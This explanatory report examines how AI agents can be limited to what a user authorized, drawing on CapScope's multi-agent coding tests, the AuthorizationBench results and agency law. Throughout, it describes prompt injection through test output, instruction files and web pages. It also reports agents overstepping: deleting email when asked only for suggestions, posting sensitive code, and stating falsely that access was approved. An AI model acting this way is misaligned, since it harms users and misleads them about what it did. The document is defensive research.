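In Hossen's tests, the service refused every unauthorized grant, yet in 49 of 53 runs of the summary task the agent's answer listed approving the access request as a next step. In two other runs, the agent stated that the access had been approved. It never pointed out that the instruction had nothing to do with the task. A user who followed the advice would grant the access personally, and a policy on the agent doesn't cover the user's own actions. People may also trust a suggestion from their assistant more than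 the same suggestion on a stranger's page.

Hossen recommends that the service report its refusals directly to the user and that the user treat the agent's summary as containing page content. Reporting refusals takes little effort, but it misses attacks that trigger no refusal, such as planted text that only distorts a summary.

A stricter defense is to limit the form of the text, as FIDES does when it lets a second model answer only "yes" or "no". This leaves an attacker little control over the text, but it rules out summaries. The user could also read each message before the agent sends it, but this takes time and is a weak check on summaries, because people ask for them to avoid reading the original.

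### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the delivery date in a contract and post it to a team channel. The agent needs to read the contract and write in the channel, so a correct policy allows both. If planted text leads the agent to post the contract's price as well, the policy still allows each call. *APEX* describes the same pattern for skills, where one skill reads a private file and another posts to a shared channel.

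*Authority Is Not a String* states that an agent using the CapScope system can move data by combining a permitted read with a permitted write, and that CapScope's path limits don't apply to search commands run through the shell. A permitted command can also do more than its name suggests. For example, running a project's tests executes the project's code, so a coding agent needs a sandbox as well as a policy.

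Stopping such leaks requires tracking data across steps. CaMeL and FIDES record where each value came from, and Databricks' session policies record what the agent has opened. Both approaches block legitimate work, and FIDES completed far fewer ordinary tasks in tests. For example, a label that keeps the contract out of the channel also keeps out the delivery date, because both come from the same file.

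For a task like this one, a second model could read the contract and return only a date in a fixed field, as in FIDES's calendar example. The agent could then post the date without seeing the price. This takes one extra model call and requires someone to declare that dates from contracts may go to the channel. It works only when the answer has a predictable form.

### Several agents under one policy

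Coding systems often divide a task among agents. One might coordinate, another run the tests, a third edit the code and a fourth check the result. If they share one policy, it has to allow everything any of them needs, so the agent that runs the tests can edit source files even though only the editing agent needs to. An attacker can exploit that permission by putting malicious instructions in the test output.

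*Authority Is Not a String* compares four ways of setting permissions for such a team. With CapScope, the coordinating agent requests separate permissions for each agent it assigns work to, and ordinary software removes any that exceed the limit for the whole task. Each agent can then make only the tool calls that its own permissions allow.

The test used five small Python projects, each with one bug. In each run, an instruction was planted in one of five places, such as the project's documentation or its test output. The planted instructions asked for actions that looked ordinary but weren't needed for the repair, such as changing a project file. Each setup was tried three times on every combination of project and place, for 75 runs per setup. All runs used the model qwen3.5-flash.

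| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Static policy, the same for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Task-specific policy shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The static policy blocked only familiar dangers, such as access to credentials, so it did almost nothing against these attacks. The task-specific policy removed permissions the repair didn't need, but it had to allow source edits for every agent. Separate permissions stopped most of the remaining attacks without causing any more repairs to fail. The agents weren't harder to fool, since they still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs with CapScope.

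Under the shared policy, 25 of the 33 successful attacks came through the documentation, the project's instruction file and skill files, which the coordinating agent normally reads. CapScope cut these 25 to three. Much of its benefit may therefore come from giving the coordinator few permissions, which would be simpler than managing permissions for every agent.

All three remaining attacks came through the project's instruction file. *Authority Is Not a String* gives two ways such attacks can succeed. An agent may get more access than its part of the work needs, such as permission to write to a whole folder. Planted text may also influence how the coordinator describes a piece of work, leading it to request the permission the attacker wants. CapScope grants that permission if it falls within the limit for the whole task.

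The main drawback is that runs took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no policy, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions. Runs might be shorter if a user could reject the first attempt, but the test had no such user. Dividing permissions also creates new ways to fail. In two of the seven unsuccessful repairs, the initial limit left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the test-running agent worked out the right fix, but the system never passed it to the agent that could make the change. In the other three, the agents fixed the bug but ran out of time.

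Progent can give each agent its own policy, but Shi and colleagues tested it with a single policy shared by a coordinator and six specialists, because all of them worked for the same user. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The shared policy worked on AgentDojo's tasks, where the attacker often needs a tool that the user's task doesn't, but it would work less well on CapScope's tests, where the attacker wants the same kind of edit as the user. Agents that work for the same user may still read very different text, which is a good reason to separate their permissions.

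Splitting a task among agents with different permissions can't help when one agent must both read the hostile text and hold the permission the attacker needs. For example, an agent that edits source code also has to read it, and anyone who contributes to the project can put hostile text in a comment.

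## Does a request in plain language authorize what the agent does?

Even a policy that allows exactly what a task needs may allow something the user never agreed to. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. The deleted emails are only promotions, so Emily loses nothing important. Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on what her request authorized.

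### Grant, evidence or goal

One can read a request as a grant of permission. Someone who asks a colleague to post a notice has given permission to post it, without signing anything. The user also owns the account, so nobody has a better claim to decide what the agent may do with it. Wu (2026) defends a legal version of this view in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, arguing that courts should presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's access rights, but only as far as the task extends. On this reading, a policy-writing model interprets the user's words much as a court interprets a contract, and text written by anyone else can't add permissions. Emily's agent overstepped, because she asked only for suggestions.

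One can also read a request as evidence of what the user would permit if asked. Requests leave out most of what people take for granted, so a system that also considers the user's habits and settings should judge better than one that reads the words alone. Evidence also comes in degrees, which lets a system demand more of it for riskier actions. Let p be the probability that the user would permit a call, B the benefit of a wanted call and H the harm of an unwanted one. Allowing the call pays off on average when

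p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, as might be true of filing a message, the system needs to be only 50% sure that the user wants it. If an unwanted payment does 99 times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system needs to be 99% sure. On this reading, an inferred policy is a forecast of what the user wants, with an error rate, and the system should ask the user about unclear cases. Claude Code's auto mode works partly this way when it searches the user's messages for signs of consent. Emily's case shows the weakness of this reading. She might have agreed to every deletion, in which case an accurate forecast could have approved them all, but she would still have lost the chance to decide.

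On a third reading, the user has stated only a goal and left the means open, often without knowing what they are. Someone who writes "fix the login bug" may not know that the faulty file exists, so it is odd to claim that they permitted an edit to it. The permission has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's settings or the company's rules. A policy-writing model may use the request to narrow those permissions, since fixing a login bug doesn't require the payment tool, but never to add to them. This limits the damage from an over-broad policy, although somebody still has to set the outer limits.

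All three readings let a system use the request to remove permissions, but they differ on whether it may also use the request to grant new ones.

### The analogy with agency law

Courts have long dealt with instructions that leave things out. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarizes the American rules. Under section 2.02, as reproduced by Open Casebook, an agent may take actions that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands the principal.

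Open Casebook gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, and the request plainly doesn't authorize setting up a research laboratory for new braking technology. The casebook also includes the question of whether the request authorizes ordering the necessary parts, which is closer to what a model has to decide when it writes a policy.

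Lawyers distinguish three kinds of authority, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* applies them to AI agents.

- Express authority comes from explicit instructions or settings. A user who writes "post the summary to my Slack" expressly authorizes the post.
- Implied authority comes from the nature of the task or from past dealings. A request to summarize unread email implies permission to open it. The firm suggests that a user who has repeatedly let an agent do a category of tasks may have given implied authority for more of them.
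- Apparent authority comes from a third party's reasonable belief, based on the principal's conduct. If a company has paid for a purchasing agent's orders for months, the supplier may reasonably believe that the next order is authorized too, even if the company has privately told the agent to stop.

Implied authority is the closest match to an inferred policy and the best support for reading a request as a grant. It is looser than least privilege, though, because "incidental" acts include some that the task could do without. Apparent authority mostly determines who bears the loss after an unauthorized act, so the company may have to pay for an order that its own policy should have blocked.

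The analogy fails for software. Under the Restatement, as Wu quotes it, programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program can't hold authority. He concludes that the company behind the agent is the one that can hold authority and exceed it. *Agency Reimagined*, by the Australian firm Thomsons, adds that AI agents can't owe duties, enter into contracts or be sued.

The law relies on the agent's reasonable understanding of its instructions. A human agent who reads them too broadly can lose a job or pay damages. *Governing AI Agents* questions whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, which make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An attacker's text, on a web page for example, can also change how a model understands its instructions, while few employees would follow such text.

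Courts also judge an act after it has happened, while an enforcer has to decide beforehand. A principal can even approve an act afterwards. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* calls this ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized. Emily could ratify a human assistant's deletions by accepting them, but an enforcer can't wait to see whether she will. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) still considers agency law useful for working out who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating the software as if it were human.

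### The user's permission may not be enough

A user can pass on only the permissions they have, and another party may claim that its permission is also needed. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a browser agent that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Wu, in March 2026 a federal district court blocked the agent from shopping there because the users' consent didn't replace Amazon's permission. An appeals court vacated that order in August, reasoning that the agent ran in the browser on the user's own computer, so the user was the one accessing Amazon.

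The appeals court left open what happens when the AI provider has more control, as it may when an agent runs on the provider's servers. Wu argues that where the agent runs shouldn't matter and that courts should ask whom it was acting for. He thinks contract law should handle a shop's objections to particular software. However courts settle this, a model that writes a policy from the request alone can't take the shop's terms into account.

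### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents go beyond what the user authorized when no enforcer stops them. They collected 44 real cases from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that would exceed the instruction.

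In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task and finds the right fix, but it exceeds its authorization by using the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

The researchers turned the 44 cases into simulated tasks and made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. They ran each task once with each combination of four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), two levels of reasoning effort (low and high) and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent could always take the unauthorized action, but it could also finish the task without it. It could consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused unauthorized proposals but never volunteered a warning.

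| Runs compared | Went beyond the authorization |
|---|---|
| All 6,864 runs | 19.2% |
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Unauthorized action directly harmful / not directly harmful (91 task pairs) | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction / ordinary pressure (87 task pairs) | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, so completing a task didn't mean they had stayed within bounds. The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance.

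The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. That doesn't follow, because the tasks tested come from reported incidents, and each puts some pressure on the agent. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

Ordinary pressures include a shortcut that is easier than the proper procedure, or a colleague without authority who makes an extra step sound reasonable. These pressures misled agents more often than malicious instructions did, and a defense that looks only for attacks would miss them. However, the benchmark uses prepared attack texts, and texts revised against each model might mislead agents more often.

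The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration, at least one run overstepped. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, the figure would be about 47%. Agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, so a developer could find where a common task needs a rule by testing it a few times.

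Nobody has tested a policy-writing model on these tasks. Nine of the fourteen types of pressure come from outside the user's instructions and settings, and a model that reads only the request would probably avoid most of them. It would still be exposed to the other five, such as a vague scope or an old instruction that no longer applies.

### What asking the user is worth

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others, and the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the gap, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to notice. Even if asking caused the whole difference, agents that asked in every run would still overstep about 14% of the time.

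In 214 of the 313 overstepping runs that included a question to the user, the agent asked only after its first unauthorized action. The simulated user also knew the exact boundary and never got tired, unlike the real people who approve nearly every permission prompt. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone treats asking as the cause of the lower rate.

### Who drew the boundary

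Each of the 44 original cases takes its boundary from the published account of an incident in which somebody regarded the agent's action as unauthorized. GLM 5.3 wrote the contract from that account, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked it against the source. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether each run included a forbidden action. Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks. One person labeled 100 runs without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts on 97.

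One of the three disagreements shows why such judgments are open to dispute. A user wanted a booking agent to have a list of performance dates, and told an AI agent to look them up in the show records and send them. Along with the dates, the AI agent sent the venue, city and ticket tier of each show, and a short memo. The human annotator counted the extra details as unauthorized, but the model counted them as context because the contract's only prohibition was on sending the full export, which included unreleased recordings and guest lists.

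Both can defend their verdict. The user asked for dates, but a booking agent usually needs to know where a show is, so the venue could count as "incidental" in the Restatement's sense. The ticket tier is harder to justify. A policy-writing model would have to make the same choice before seeing the records.

The overall rate of 19.2% could be too high or too low. Readers may find some of the listed boundaries too strict, which would make it too high. But the judge looked only for actions listed in the contract, so it missed any other overstep, which would make the rate too low. The agreement on 97 of 100 runs mostly measures whether a person and a model apply the same list in the same way, so it doesn't show that the contracts are right.

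### When the request points to someone else's instructions

Suppose a user gets an email from their manager and, without reading it, tells an agent, "Do what my manager's email asks." The email contains requests to send the manager the quarterly sales figures, book a room for Thursday, and forward the customer list to a consultant at an outside address.

If the request is a grant, the user has let the manager choose the tasks, but it would be unreasonable to assume the user agreed to everything an email could contain. If the request is evidence, it suggests that the user expects ordinary work from this manager. The email adds no evidence about what the user would permit, since someone else wrote it. If the request is only a goal, the email fills in details within existing limits. On each reading, the email gets some of the user's authority, but not all of it.

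One can write this as an intersection of three sets of actions:

allowed = E ∩ R ∩ U

Here E is what the email asks for, R is what the user could reasonably have expected when making the request, and U is what the user may do. E comes from untrusted content and U from existing account permissions, so only R has to be inferred. A policy-writing model can draft R before anyone opens the email, using the request and trusted facts such as the manager's address and the company's usual work. The email can then affect which actions in R the agent takes, but it can't add any to R. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents under fixed permissions, similarly lets delegation preserve or narrow a permission but never widen it.

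The sales figures and the room would probably fall within R. The customer list probably wouldn't, because it sends personal data outside the company, so the agent should show the user that specific action and ask for approval. This applies even if the manager wrote the email. An employee who read it might have wondered why a consultant needed the list, and the user skipped that judgment by delegating the email unread.

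The agent also has to make sure it is following the right text. The user's authority shouldn't extend to a forged message, or to a stranger's reply quoted below the manager's own words. Conseca let a planted instruction through in a task like this, and Progent would leave an approver to decide what belongs in R.

AuthorizationBench doesn't settle the question. Some of its tasks include forged approvals or people without authority who press for extra steps, and giving in counts as overstepping. But the user hadn't asked the agent to follow those people's instructions.

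### An argument against inferring permissions at all

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two checks that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has. Per-call authorization determines whether the agent may make a particular call with the values it contains. If an agent may issue refunds and the software accepts any well-formed account number, the model's output in effect determines who gets the money.

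One researcher examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. By default, all three control which tools an agent has, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. In his demonstration, a fixed output stands in for a compromised model and tries to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's standard code made the change. ScopeGate, a control he built, blocked the same call because the attacker's account wasn't on the list of verified accounts.

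ScopeGate is ordinary code that checks whether the policy lists the tool, restricted arguments have approved values, and any amount of money is within a limit. It also requires a key that prevents the same action from running twice, and it denies any call that doesn't meet all these conditions. It stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but with so few, even a gate that wrongly blocks 26% of legitimate calls would allow all 10 about one time in 20.

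Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular for a model to write or expand its own limits, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the limits. He therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even before deployment. This requirement would rule out task-derived policies.

The circularity is a real problem when the model that sets the limits has read the attacker's text. It is much weaker when a separate model writes the policy from the request alone, because that model never sees a planted email. The separate model may still misread the request or be misled by a poisoned tool description, but those are different problems. Code written without a model's help can also be wrong. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because its check against the limit didn't catch that value.

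Like any fixed policy, an operator's list also permits more than a single task needs. It is better for an inferred policy to rank below the operator's rules, as it could in Gemini CLI, and narrow them for each request. This fits the view that a request states a goal. The arrangement works less well for personal assistants, whose users have no operator to write the lists.

### Signed records of what the user approved

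A system can also let a model draft the permissions, which take effect only after the user approves them in a form that others can check. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) argues that an authorization should be an object whose scope can be checked independently, rather than an informal statement that someone approved an action. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for purchases, and its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of its principles. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

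Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, and the user won't be available when it does.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops. The Payment Mandate limits the amount, the payee and the means of payment.
2. The agent repeats back what it understands the user to want. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, displays the mandates. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The signature also ties the mandates to this agent's cryptographic key.
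3. When the price drops, the shop signs a description of the exact purchase, and the agent signs matching "closed" mandates.
4. The shop and the payment provider check in ordinary code that the purchase stays within the limits of the open mandates.

If the user is present, they approve the final purchase directly. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes mandates as a durable record of consent. Such a record could help in a dispute over what the user authorized, because a chat message often leaves that unclear.

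Under the protocol, the agent still has to infer product codes and price limits from the sentence about shoes. The specification doesn't define how. The signature shows that the user approved these limits, but not that they read them carefully or that the limits match what they wanted. AP2 also accepts signatures made with a trusted agent provider's key, so the user's own key may not be involved. If the agent has already read planted text, that text can also influence the limits it drafts.

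Still, a shoe, a shop and a price are much easier to check than a regular expression. A mandate would also help with the manager's email, because if the email asked for concert tickets, the user would see the tickets and the price before signing. AP2 does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

*Agent libOS* applies the same caution beyond payments. The user chooses explicitly between always allowing, always denying and being asked each time, and a one-time approval creates a permission that works only once. The system never turns a user's written reply into a general-purpose permission. This avoids auto mode's most common mistake, treating a loosely related message as consent, but the user has to make more decisions.

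Signed mandates suit purchases because a few facts describe a purchase completely. No short list of facts does that for "Fix the login bug", and a user who could check a list of the files to be edited would hardly need the agent to find the bug. For requests like that, a signature would add little. Firm outer limits on what the agent may do, and a chance to review the result before it takes effect, serve the user better.
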